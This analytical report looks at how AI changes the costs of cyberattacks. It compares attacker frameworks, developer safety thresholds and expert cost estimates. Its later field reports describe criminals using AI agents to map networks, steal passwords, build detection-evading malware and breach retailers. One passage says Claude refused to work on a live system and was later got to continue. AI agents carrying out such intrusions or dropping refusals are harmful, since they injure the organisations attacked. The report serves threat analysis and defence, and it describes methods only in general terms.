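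Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five levels but applied them to the theft of algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better, rather than model weights. Someone can give away a valuable insight in a short conversation, so eavesdropping or reading a researcher's screen could be enough to steal it. In a theft of weights, either method would be at most one step in a much longer operation. The second report lists 44 methods, six of them specific to insights, and its experts worried most about spies who recruit or deceive employees.

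This comparison keeps the attackers' resources the same. Ten professionals with $1 million would sensibly spend much more of it on people if they wanted an insight than if they wanted the weights. An attacker's level is therefore not enough to estimate its cost profile.

An attacker's methods also don't reliably show its level. The experts thought even OC1 attackers could use exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, since these methods depend on the victim's mistakes. More capable attackers can use them too. Volt Typhoon, for example, probably used the login stored on a firewall.

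### Britain's three classes

*The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024), by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), uses a simpler scheme with three classes of attacker. The first contains only highly capable states. The second contains less capable states, organised crime groups and companies that sell hacking to governments. The third contains hacktivists, opportunistic criminals and less-skilled hackers for hire.

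Unlike RAND, the NCSC distinguishes between the phases of an attack. It forecast how much AI would help each class of attacker by 2025 with reconnaissance, phishing and passwords, tools, lateral movement and exfiltration. It expected novices, the third class, to gain the most in phishing but nothing in lateral movement, where it expected minimal help for the other two classes.

For tools, meaning malware and exploits, the NCSC expected AI to give novices a moderate gain, because they started from a low base, and organised criminals and middling states only a minimal one. It saw a "realistic possibility" of a gain for the most capable states, some of which might own enough malware to train a model on. The forecast assumed no major AI breakthrough, and its predictions about tools are out of date now that models can find thousands of candidate flaws. It is still a good reason not to assume that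 AI helps attackers steadily more, or steadily less, as their capability rises.

The second class is also too broad for a study of costs. It includes both i-Soon, which sold individual inboxes to police bureaus and had almost no exploits, and Cl0p, which built each campaign around an exploit.

### Where the known operations fit

The next table shows where some operations from earlier sections fall on RAND's scale. Most of the hours, and the total for Cl0p, come from the invented examples in those sections, so the placements are rough.

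| Operation | Resources | Closest level | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacktivist with a rented DDoS service | One person, $20 a month | OC1 | The scale ignores publicity |
| Ransomware affiliate attacking one firm | One to three people, a few thousand dollars | OC2 | Others supply the software and often the access |
| i-Soon hacking one inbox | A price of $10,000–75,000 | OC2 or OC3 | The customer is a state |
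| Cl0p's MOVEit campaign | Perhaps ten people and $750,000 | OC3 | About $270 for each organisation affected |
| Volt Typhoon in one network | 800 hours over five years | OC2 or OC3 by labour, OC5 by duration | Very little work spread over a very long time |
| Handala's second team | 20 hours and another team's access | OC1 by labour, OC4 by access | Most of the work came earlier |

In RAND's levels, people, time and money increase together, but Volt Typhoon doesn't fit that pattern. The 800 hours in the table are about five months of full-time work for one person, far less than ten people could do in several months. Yet the operation lasted years, which only OC5 allows for. The group's whole campaign, with hundreds of victims, several zero-days and its own relay system, looks more like OC4.

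The ranking of Cl0p's MOVEit campaign depends on what counts as one operation. The whole campaign fits OC3, the level at which RAND puts many well-known criminal groups. Its assumed cost is within an amateur's budget if it is divided among the 2,773 organisations that Emsisoft counted. However, an organisation that had prepared only for attackers willing to spend $1,000 on it would still have lost its files.

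Handala's second team had access to the victim before the operation began, which RAND's definitions rule out for outside attackers below OC4. Ranking the team on its own work alone would place it several levels too low, and the NCSC's scheme would class the Handala persona with novices.

Even operations that fit the same level well can spend their money on very different things. Suppose Cl0p and a ransomware crew, both at OC3, each spend $750,000. Cl0p spends $500,000 of it on an exploit, while the crew spends it all on manual work inside a few dozen networks that it entered with bought passwords. If AI cut the price of exploits by 90%, Cl0p's costs would fall by 60% and the crew's would stay the same.

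Even among thieves, OC3 includes attackers who spend their budgets very differently. An insider spends almost nothing on getting in, while ten outside hackers may spend most of their budget on it. RAND grouped them because defending against them takes a similar investment, even though the defences differ. That grouping makes sense for companies planning their security budgets, as RAND intended, but some risk models now use the levels to describe who might misuse AI.

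### Who the AI developers have in mind

AI developers publish frameworks with thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for cyberattacks, High and Critical. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind's models, has one. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 report quotes the thresholds that Anthropic and Meta had in January. Anthropic has since issued five new versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), most recently version 3.4 in July, so its January wording may no longer apply.

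| Threshold | Attacker | Target | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | None named | "Reasonably hardened targets", or any useful software flaw | Attacks on a larger scale |
| OpenAI, Critical | None named | "Hardened" systems, many of them critical | None named |
| Google | None named | None named | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | None named | None named | "Sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" |
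| Meta, Cyber 1 | None named | A company network with up-to-date protection | The break-in itself |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | None named | Popular, well-secured software | Working exploits before defenders can fix the flaws |
| Meta, Cyber 3 | None named, but in effect fraudsters | People and companies | "Widespread economic damage" |

None of the four developers names an attacker, which is surprising because the Forum concludes that the frameworks focus on AI helping low-skilled attackers. Of the six companies whose thresholds the Forum quotes, only Amazon and Microsoft mention a level of skill. Amazon's attacker is "moderately skilled", with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking. Microsoft's most serious level includes both low-skilled attackers and "a well-resourced and expert actor", making it the clearest exception to the Forum's finding that frameworks rarely cover well-resourced,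 expert groups.

OpenAI's Critical threshold doesn't need to specify how skilled or well-resourced the attacker is, because the model is supposed to do the work. A model reaches the threshold by developing zero-day exploits for many well-protected systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached this threshold, and on 1 September its *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. The framework has no higher cyber level, so it would rate a later model the same as Astra even if that model were much better at, for example, staying hidden. OpenAI plans to revise the framework, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

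The online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the High threshold requires automation, although AI might greatly strengthen human hackers before it can replace them. The objection is partly right. OpenAI's wording covers any model that removes bottlenecks to larger operations, "including by" automating them, which leaves some room for other kinds of help. But because the threshold is about scale, it could miss a model that only helped Volt Typhoon's operators understand one weakly protected network at a time.

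Google's threshold is the broadest. A model reaches it by giving enough help with "high impact cyber attacks" to cause severe harm beyond what would occur without generative AI. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google specifies that the help goes to "low to medium resourced actors". The cyber threshold has no such limit, so it can cover help to states as well as novices. Google's testers therefore have to decide which attackers to consider when they choose test scenarios.

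Google does use RAND's scheme, but to decide how well to guard a model's weights against theft. It acknowledges that well-resourced states might want a model with strong hacking skills, yet it recommends security only slightly above RAND's second level, which is meant to stop most OC2 attacks. One reason is that automated defences may limit the damage from a stolen model. The agency that steals such a model could easily be the one that uses it for hacking.

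Anthropic's January threshold gave three examples of what it covered: finding new chains of zero-days, developing complex malware, and running extensive intrusions that are hard to detect. The third describes Volt Typhoon well, and no other threshold in the Forum's list mentions avoiding detection. However, the threshold applied to destructive attacks, so it would not cover a spy who needed the same stealth to copy the engineering firm's drawings.

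Meta's thresholds come closest to separating attackers by cost profile, perhaps unintentionally. They cover breaking into a whole company network, which ransomware crews do by hand; exploiting popular software before anyone can fix it, which is Cl0p's method; and mass fraud, which is a scalable attack in Herley's sense. Meta has no threshold for access that an intruder keeps for years.

The thresholds do not refer to specific attackers, but the targets and skills they cover matter more to some than to others. Zero-days and hardened systems matter most to Cl0p and to states that need access to one well-protected organisation, and much less to affiliates who buy their logins.

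The same emphasis appears in the five tasks that the Forum says may show whether a model has crossed a threshold: planning attacks, discovering zero-day exploits, developing complex malware, gaining higher privileges or moving through a network, and attacking a hardened target without human help. The list has no separate entry for keeping access over time, sorting stolen data, negotiating a ransom or publicising an attack.

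## Expert estimates of phase costs and of AI's effect

Security experts' estimates lend some support to the emphasis on exploits in the AI developers' frameworks. Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's offensive security experts, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, what it would take to repeat thirteen well-known attacks. On average, the experts attributed more of the cost to weaponization than to any other phase. But the survey covers few attackers like those in the leaks and advisories.

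### Thirteen famous attacks

Rodriguez and colleagues chose attacks since 2010 that involved state espionage, or that caused or could have caused catastrophic loss of life or significant economic damage.

| Kind of attack | Cases |
|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | Stuxnet (2010), Ukraine's power grid (2015) |
| Destructive attacks and ransomware | WannaCry (2017), NotPetya (2017), Ireland's health service (2021) |
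| State espionage | Duqu 2.0 (2015), US Office of Personnel Management (2015), SolarWinds (2020), Microsoft (2023) |
| Large data breaches | Target (2013), Anthem (2015), Equifax (2017), Marriott (2018) |

Each expert took two cases and read a description of what the attackers did in each phase of the kill chain. The expert then estimated how many days of work and how much money a Google security expert of median skill would need for each phase without AI. Seven cases had two experts and six had one. Afterward, the experts reviewed one another's reasoning and could revise their own estimates.

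The researchers priced the days at $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the attack's total cost. The last column below appears to count the cases in which a phase met that threshold.

| Phase | Average share of cost | Average cost | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 35.94% | $206,700 | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19.20% | $44,800 | 7 |
| Actions on objectives | 17.60% | $525,000 | 5 |
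| Actions on objectives, without SolarWinds | 11.00% | $16,500 | |
| Exploitation | 9.82% | $19,300 | 4 |
| Delivery | 8.30% | $15,800 | 4 |
| Command and control | 6.40% | $17,300 | 3 |
| Installation | 3.20% | $8,300 | 2 |

In large data breaches, the bottlenecks were spread more evenly across the phases than in other attacks. AI that makes a single phase cheap would therefore save less in such a breach. If all seven phases cost the same, each would take 14% of the total, and cutting the cost of one by 90% would save 13%. The same cut to weaponization, at its average share of 36%, would save 32%. (All seven phases of a perfectly even attack would count as bottlenecks, so in this survey the word means little more than a phase with a noticeable cost.)

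The SolarWinds attack strongly affects the results. Hackers hid a backdoor in updates to a network management program and then spied on some of the organisations that installed them. Without this case, the average cost of actions on objectives falls from $525,000 to $16,500. If the average shares cover all thirteen attacks, this phase made up about 97% of the cost of SolarWinds. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that weaponization and reconnaissance took the most resources, but in dollars this is true only without SolarWinds. Leaving SolarWinds out also removes one of only four espionage cases.

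Following Haga, Meland and Sindre's *Breaking the Cyber Kill Chain by Modelling Resource Costs* (2020), the survey split attacks into phases, which are easier to estimate than whole attacks, and asked for ranges instead of single figures, so that the answers would apply more generally. But the published results are single averages, which don't show how uncertain the shares may be. If weaponization takes 40 to 120 days and the other phases together take 60 to 100, weaponization's share could be from 29% to 67%.

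### Whose costs are these?

None of the thirteen cases is a hacktivist or DDoS attack. In a separate analysis of incident records from Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, Rodriguez and colleagues say DDoS attacks are difficult because attackers must produce enough traffic, get past defences, keep the attack going and hide its source. They don't mention choosing targets or getting publicity, which probably take most of the effort in campaigns like NoName057(16)'s.

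The survey also has little data on ransomware crews. Western governments attribute WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to Russian military intelligence, so the attack on Ireland's health service is the only one in it that was clearly the work of a criminal ransomware crew. One or two experts estimated that attack's cost.

Choosing high-impact attacks makes sense in a study of severe risks, but it probably raises weaponization's share of the cost. Suppose the sample also included 100 ordinary attacks in which weaponization took 5% of the cost because the attackers bought or reused their tools. Its average share across all 113 attacks would be below 9%, too low to count as a bottleneck.

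Pricing the work at Google's salaries can also change which phase looks most expensive. Suppose weaponization takes 100 days of work, while command and control takes five days and $7,000 of servers. Command and control makes up 8% of the combined cost at Google's rate of about $2,000 a day, but 60% at the wages of i-Soon's hackers, about $48 a day.

The low figure for installation doesn't reflect the work of long-term espionage either, because installation means placing a backdoor, while an intruder like Volt Typhoon has to keep its access for years. In the earlier example of a five-year intrusion, upkeep took 75% of the labour. The Mandiant analysis lists persistence and avoiding detection among the difficulties of using malware, but the survey has no separate phase for either.

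### Nine scenarios, from phishing to espionage

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025 by the non-profit organisation SaferAI and its collaborators, estimates how much more harm attackers would do if they used AI. It multiplies four risk factors:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

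An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each MITRE tactic it needs. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, describes how researchers first estimate the factors for attackers without AI, then ask experts how the factors would change if AI models reached certain benchmark scores. The researchers combine the answers by random sampling.

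SaferAI applied this to nine scenarios, which it ranked on RAND's scale of operational capacity.

| Level | Attack | Target | Expected harm with the best AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and invoice fraud | Small and medium-sized organisations | Largest increase |
| OC2 | Data theft using bought passwords | Organisations with sensitive data | Increase |
| OC2 | Stealing passwords to sell | Small and medium-sized companies | Increase |
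| OC3 | DDoS, sometimes with a ransom demand | Banks and other companies | Increase |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Companies with 75–250 employees | Increase |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Large companies | Decrease |
| OC4 | Sabotage | Regional electricity company | Increase |
| OC4 | Sabotage | Major electricity company | Increase |
| OC5 | Espionage using malware that rewrites itself | Large defence contractor | Decrease |

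Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 employees, such as the engineering firm. SaferAI asked 43 experts to take part, and nine agreed. Each imagined an AI model that could solve a particular hacking task and all easier ones, and estimated the risk factors for a crew that used it. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. Each expert had to provide 50 estimates per round, so SaferAI used simulated experts for the other eight scenarios. These were copies of the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five kinds of security specialist. One human expert checked the simulated experts' answers for implausible values.

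Simulated experts also estimated the ransomware scenario, so SaferAI could compare them with the human experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans predicted much larger increases in total harm, sometimes more than ten times as large. The other eight results may therefore be too low.

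In the models, AI does not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. None of the four risk factors explains most of the increase across the scenarios. The simulated experts attributed the large effect on phishing to AI's ability to research victims and write personalised emails. This is plausible, but SaferAI measured AI's ability with Cybench and BountyBench, which test technical hacking. Neither benchmark tests how well a model deceives people, so the effect on phishing, the largest in the study, is one of those they are least suited to measure.

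### Where a ransomware crew has room to improve

For most steps, the ransomware scenario includes a chance of success before AI. The last column below shows how much the overall chance of success would grow if AI made that step certain to succeed and changed nothing else.

| Step | Chance of success without AI | Overall chance multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 60% | 1.7 |
| Execution (running the attacker's code) | 50% | 2.0 |
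| Privilege escalation (gaining higher access rights) | 70% | 1.4 |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 1.5 |
| Impact (encrypting the files) | 80% | 1.25 |
| Getting the victim to pay | About 30% | 3.3 |

Getting victims to pay leaves the most room for improvement, but the experts doubted that AI could help much with it. Some thought a model could find more damaging data or write more persuasively. Others replied that company policy often decides whether a victim pays, and that a model good at hacking is not necessarily good at negotiating.

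The experts also disagreed about lateral movement. Some thought even a capable model would not outperform skilled humans, while others expected large gains from automating hours of trial and error, though repeated attempts could set off alarms. They agreed more about initial access, because the harder benchmark tasks involve exploiting real software flaws, and a model that can solve them could probably also break into a company.

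The leaked records show that LockBit was charging affiliates only about $777 for its lite panel by the time of the leak. The experts had cited its earlier demand for a deposit of one bitcoin as one reason AI would not create many new attackers. Joining a ransomware group may therefore be less of a barrier than they assumed, though new affiliates still have to get victims to pay.

Multiplying such phase-by-phase figures together can also give a badly wrong overall estimate. The first five steps in the table multiply to about 11%, but a similar calculation in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gave only about a seventh of the estimate based on test evidence.

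### Does AI make spies less dangerous?

In SaferAI's models, AI reduces the expected harm from espionage. This is hard to believe, because a spy who finds AI unhelpful can stop using it. The explanations in the paper suggest that the decrease comes largely from the paper's method.

The simulated experts thought that the AI models of 2025 would sometimes mislead elite hackers or slow them down. They expected only small effects, but small effects on several factors compound because expected harm is the product of the four factors. If each factor falls by 5%, expected harm falls by 19%.

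The shape of the estimates matters too. For quantities such as damage, SaferAI calculated the average from a low value *a*, a best guess *m* and a high value *b*:

average = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

Suppose the damage without AI is most likely $10 million, with a range of $1 million to $100 million. The average is $23.5 million. A simulated expert who thinks AI makes the attack worse might raise the best guess to $12 million but narrow the range to $5 million to $20 million. The average then falls to about $12.2 million, so AI appears to have roughly halved the damage even though the expert's best guess rose by 20%.

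The paper reports that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the ones they started from, both for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The apparent fall in espionage risk is therefore very weak evidence that AI makes spies less dangerous. The scenario also covers only one kind of espionage, theft using custom malware, so it provides little evidence about groups that live off the land, meaning they use legitimate tools already on the target's systems.

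All of SaferAI's results are also quickly becoming outdated. Its "state of the art" scenario assumed a model that could solve 55% of the Cybench tasks attempted and 12.5% of those in BountyBench. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, estimated that in February 2026 the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate it would have grown about eightfold between October 2025 and December 2026, and two models released since the estimate substantially exceeded the trend. SaferAI's other scenario, in which AI solves every benchmark task, may now be more relevant, and SaferAI predicts higher total harm in that scenario.

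### Britain's forecasts, 2024 to 2026

Britain's NCSC gives ratings instead of numbers. The table shows its full January 2024 forecast for the three classes of attacker described earlier. The ratings, from weakest to strongest, are "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift".

| Phase | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
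|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Social engineering, phishing, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Tools (malware, exploits) | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Lateral movement | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Exfiltration | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

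The NCSC expected AI to help with exfiltration partly because models can summarise data quickly, which lets attackers identify what is worth stealing. It also expected attackers to analyse stolen data faster with AI. Faster analysis would have helped i-Soon and its customers, who struggled to process the data they had. The table has no row for keeping access over time or for publicity.

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, no longer rates each phase separately. The NCSC now expects the most significant development to be AI's help with finding and exploiting software flaws, which its first forecast said would continue to depend on human experts. It also considers it highly likely that by 2027 skilled attackers will use AI to avoid detection and work on a larger scale. The new forecast implies that AI will help attackers who rely on exploits, such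 as Cl0p, more than the 2024 table suggested.

According to the 2025 forecast, fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. That now looks too cautious about what AI models can do, since OpenAI's Astra model has reached the company's Critical threshold for hacking without human help. But this capability doesn't show that attackers are using it.

The NCSC has since extended its projections to 2028 in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*. Its annual review, in the chapter *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), says AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals but highly likely to let them work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale. The IT Nerd (2026), in *UK warns AI-powered ransomware will likely target critical infrastructure by 2028*, reports that the review says AI is speeding up reconnaissance, social engineering, flaw discovery and exploit development.

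Most successful attacks still use unpatched flaws, stolen passwords or deception, according to the same review. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports the agency's view that attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale by 2028. If so, AI would help attackers who take whatever is vulnerable, including some state hackers, even if they have no new flaws to use.

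There is less evidence of harm than these warnings would suggest. Martin (2026) writes in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software companies are finding and fixing far more flaws, but experts have not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Defenders may be benefiting first, or attackers may not yet have needed the extra flaws.

### Where the estimates agree

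The three sets of estimates measure different things. Google's experts estimated what phases cost without AI, SaferAI estimated changes in harm, and the NCSC judged how much AI would help. The table groups their phases so that the estimates are roughly comparable.

| Phase | Share of cost without AI (Google's experts) | Among the steps AI helps most (SaferAI) | Expected help from AI (NCSC, 2024) |
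|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 19% | Unclear | Moderate or higher |
| Building tools and exploits | 36% | Unclear | Minimal to moderate |
| Getting in | 18% | Yes | High for phishing |
| Installing a backdoor and controlling it | 10% | No | Not rated |
| Spreading through the network | Part of the last phase | Yes, in the detailed results | None or minimal |
| Taking data | Part of the last phase | No | High |

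SaferAI and the NCSC agree most clearly that AI helps attackers get in, especially by deceiving people. Reconnaissance also looks important, since Google's experts found it costly and the NCSC expects AI to help with it. SaferAI's ranking can't confirm this because some of its models treat reconnaissance and tool preparation as certain to succeed, and count any improvement in them under later steps. Those two phases made up over half the cost in Google's survey.

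The estimates differ most on lateral movement. SaferAI's summary lists only execution, impact and initial access as the tactics that gain most from AI, but its detailed results also include lateral movement and privilege escalation. The NCSC's 2024 table predicts that AI will barely help any attacker with lateral movement. The disagreement matters more for ransomware crews, which do much of their work in this phase, than for Cl0p, which can usually skip it.

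Google's experts and the NCSC's 2024 forecast could both have been right about tools, though they seem to disagree here too, because a phase can be expensive even if AI does little to make it cheaper. If AI cuts the cost of weaponization by 10%, the average attack in Google's survey becomes only 3.6% cheaper. Models have become better at finding flaws since 2024, which makes larger savings more plausible, at least for attackers who build their own exploits.

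Expert estimates depend heavily on the attack scenario chosen. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, the crew gets in through a flaw in a public web application. The human experts said that finding flaws and writing exploits took the most time, and that AI could drastically reduce that time. Affiliates who buy a working login for $1,000 skip that work, so the same AI model would save them much less time. If SaferAI had asked about such a crew, the experts might have said that lateral movement took the most time.

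The estimates are also less independent than they look. SaferAI started from Rodriguez and colleagues' list of attack types, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adapts the same group's diagram of the attack chain. If the original list covers long-term access or publicity too thinly, later studies may have the same gap.

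## Field reports of attackers using AI

Some of the experts' disagreements can now be checked against what real attackers have done. During 2026, security companies published detailed accounts of criminals who handed part of an intrusion to an AI agent, a model that can run commands, read the results and choose what to try next. There is much less detail about spies, and even less about hacktivists.

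| Case | What AI did | What people did | How investigators know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aur0ra ransomware group | Mapped networks, searched for passwords, moved between machines | Broke in, deployed the ransomware | Files from the attackers' AI coding assistant |
| 3AM ransomware affiliate | Probably retried failed commands | Probably chose each next step | Timing and mistakes in the commands |
| Rhysida ransomware affiliate | Reconnaissance, tools, notes between sessions | Chose targets, approved sensitive actions | The attacker's exposed server |
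| Thief of credit card data | Almost the whole attack | Typed a few short instructions per target | The attacker's server and checks on victims' websites |
| SilkParasite, a China-linked espionage campaign | Sped up the building of tools | Designed and built the tools | Investigators' assessment |

### What investigators can see

An AI agent usually runs on the attacker's own computers, so the victim sees its commands but not the agent. The fullest accounts therefore come from attackers who left their files open to the internet. *Caught in 4K*, by the security company CloudSEK, describes a server that held the tools and command history of a Russian-speaking affiliate of Aur0ra (also written Aurora). CloudSEK found similar servers belonging to a Rhysida affiliate and a Chinese-speaking thief. According to Panwar, the thief ran a fleet of AI coding agents, partly to steal from cryptocurrency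 companies.

These servers record failed attacks as well as successful ones, whereas victims may never notice a failure. But the servers' owners were careless enough to leave them open. More careful attackers may use AI differently and are less likely to appear in such a report.

An AI company can read the prompts that attackers send it, but not the ones they send to other companies. The credit card thief used an Anthropic model to direct the campaign and the Chinese models GLM and DeepSeek for most of the hacking, so no single developer could have seen the whole attack. If attackers run a downloaded model on their own machines, its developer can't see any of their prompts.

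Sometimes investigators have only the malware. IBM concluded from the unusually thorough comments and clear variable names in a backdoor called Slopoly that AI had probably written it. One comment wrongly described the program as "polymorphic", meaning that it can change its own code. Clues like these can show that a model wrote a program, but not how much time this saved the attacker.

### Aur0ra: AI between the break-in and the encryption

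The security company Sophos recovered files from Cursor, an AI coding assistant, that show how Aur0ra's operators used agents. Markovic (2026) reports in *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* that the operators gave the agents working logins, a target and an objective. The agents mapped the network, searched shared folders, documents and backups for passwords, and moved from machine to machine with little human input. In some networks they gained control of the Windows domain. Three of those victims later appeared on Aur0ra's leak site.

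The agents still needed supervision. One operator told an agent to stop guessing administrators' passwords and find quieter methods. Another instruction was to find the backup servers, which a ransomware crew has to disable if it wants the victim to pay. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* adds that the assistant did not always achieve what the operators asked.

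The group had also used AI before its attacks, to test whether its tools could get past security software. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an operation from May 2026 that the same group may have run. About a dozen agents wrote malware and tested it against three security products, each on its own virtual machine. They produced nearly 80 modules and more than 70 ways of avoiding detection, and the amount of work this took did not depend on how many targets the operator would attack. The operator later used the results in a ransomware attack.

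Published counts of Aur0ra's victims differ. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Gambit Security, which studied the affiliate's use of Cursor, counted ten victims in April and May. OODAloop cites a Reuters count of at least seven confirmed breaches. CloudSEK reports more than 20 targets between April and July, and Cyber Security News' *Ransomware Hacker Uses AI to Plan Cyberattacks Against More Than 20 Organizations* reports that the affiliate gained substantial access to 17 of them. The counts cover different periods and use different definitions of a victim. The Gambit and CloudSEK counts are also not independent, because both companies apparently analysed the same exposed server.

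### 3AM: an agent inferred from its timing

In September 2026 an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group broke into a group of British schools. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes an investigation by the security company Bitdefender. Bitdefender never saw the attacker's computer, so it had to infer the use of AI from the commands.

When a command failed, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the attacker had changed one detail or rewritten the whole command. A person would normally take longer to rewrite a command. Moving on to a new task took several minutes, which suggests someone was reading the results and deciding what to do. One command also contained connection details that contradicted the manual for the schools' backup software, a typical mistake for a model working from memory. According to Woollacott (2026), in *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid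 AI' ransomware capabilities*, a person seems to have picked the objectives while an agent carried them out and retried what failed.

Bitdefender based the timing argument on only nine retries. Baciu also acknowledges that a person may have copied commands and results back and forth between a chatbot and the network. In that case, a model would still have written the commands, but the affiliate would have saved less labour.

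Apart from the program that encrypted the files, the attacker relied mainly on tools that come with Windows and a few public ones. AI probably did some of the extra work that this approach, known as living off the land, requires for each victim. It seems to have helped the attacker connect the separate networks of several schools, where one wrong detail stops the connection from working, though error messages help to find the mistake.

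### Rhysida: wide attempts, ordinary successes

The Rhysida affiliate used an open-source coding agent for reconnaissance, building tools and tracking the work. IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026), which summarises CloudSEK's investigation, reports that each victim had a folder of tasks, facts and progress notes, which a new session could read to continue where the last one had stopped. The operator chose the targets, and the agent was not to try stolen passwords without permission.

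Most of the attempts failed. The operator scanned hundreds of thousands of British web addresses for one flaw without a confirmed success, built an exploit for another flaw but never found a real system to use it on, and tried common passwords on many accounts without getting into any.

The successful break-ins relied on simpler weaknesses. Some companies' remote-access systems accepted passwords from earlier leaks and did not require a second login step. A forestry company had left a default administrator password in place. The most productive method exploited a known flaw in Metabase, a data analysis program, on servers whose owners had not installed the fix. Because Metabase connects to an organisation's databases, the operator obtained login details for more than a hundred databases. ThreatRoundup's *A Rhysida Affiliate Left Its Whole Playbook on an Open Server* gives the same explanation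 of the break-ins, but it too relies on CloudSEK.

IntelFusions concludes that the agent mainly reduced the effort needed to keep trying many targets at once. This seems right, and it means even a low success rate can be worthwhile. An operator who spends a week building an exploit that never works loses a week's labour, but loses much less if an agent did most of the work.

Investigators disagree about who was responsible. CloudSEK attributes the activity to a Russian-speaking Rhysida affiliate because of the notes and the ransomware on the server. Hunt.io had earlier studied overlapping infrastructure and thought a Chinese-speaking crew was using a toolkit written by Russian speakers.

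### Was the forecast for lateral movement wrong?

In 2024 the NCSC expected AI to give attackers little or no help with lateral movement by 2025. Aur0ra is strong evidence that AI now helps more than that, and 3AM is weaker evidence. Both cases date from 2026, so the forecast may still have been right for the period it covered.

Some of SaferAI's experts expected large gains from the kind of trial and error that the 3AM agent seems to have automated. Aur0ra's operator evidently shared the experts' worry that repeated attempts could set off alarms.

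The reports describe work that agents did, but not how long the same people would have taken without them. Suppose a crew spends 100 hours on each victim, 60 of them on mapping the network, finding passwords and moving between machines. If agents reduce those 60 hours to six hours of supervision, each victim takes 46 hours and the crew can attack more than twice as many firms in the same time. If one attack in five succeeded before, the crew would still break into more firms unless the agents' noise cut the success rate to below about one in eleven.

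A spy who needs one particular network can't make the same trade.

### Sorting files, and breaking a firewall

Ransomware crews also use AI after they break in, according to Bob McArdle, a researcher at the security company TrendAI. He says that crews use it to find the most important data and that some let chatbots handle the start of negotiations, but he thinks the overall process has not changed (Coker, 2026). Sophos (2026) similarly found that AI's most immediate effect on cybercrime was speed, not new types of attack.

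McArdle expects larger changes in 2027. If agents can find and exploit weak systems quickly, he thinks the logins that access brokers sell will lose value and brokers will start to sell higher access rights instead. He also expects more groups to sell stolen data as AI makes it easier to pick out the valuable parts. This would matter most when victims refuse to pay, because the groups could still make money from the data.

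Agents also make mistakes that can expose an intruder. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* describes an intrusion at an Australian utility in which Claude tried to change a firewall's settings. When its first method failed, it downloaded the whole configuration, edited it and uploaded the new version, and the firewall became unreachable. An unexplained outage might not matter much to a ransomware crew that intends to stop the victim's work anyway, but it could end the operation for a group like Volt Typhoon, which may want to stay in a utility's network for years.

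Models sometimes refuse to take part. In another intrusion, Claude stopped when it recognised that the system was live and saw no proof that the operator had permission to test it, but the operator later got it to continue. Refusals therefore delay attackers somewhat but don't reliably stop them.

### Broad and tailored, at $25 a target

A campaign against online retailers in the summer of 2026 came close to the broad but tailored attacks that Carlini and colleagues had predicted. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) reconstructs the campaign from the operator's server. The agents probed each company to choose a way in, and their routes mostly differed between companies. Between 10 and 15 September the operator started 105 attacks, and at least 27 companies were breached to some degree. The operator stole details of at least 600,000 unexpired credit cards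 from two companies and put card-stealing code on the websites of five.

Sela, who works for Gambit Security, relied partly on the agents' own records of their success, which is risky because a model's records can include successes that never happened. Gambit checked many of these records against the stolen data and the victims' websites and found them accurate.

In the operator's own review, the average cost was $25.46 per target, ranging from $3.13 to $79.31. If one attack in four succeeds, as the September figures suggest, AI costs roughly $100 for each company breached. A LockBit affiliate whose victims paid the typical ransom could afford about $1,300 per victim, so AI costs at this level would hardly matter.

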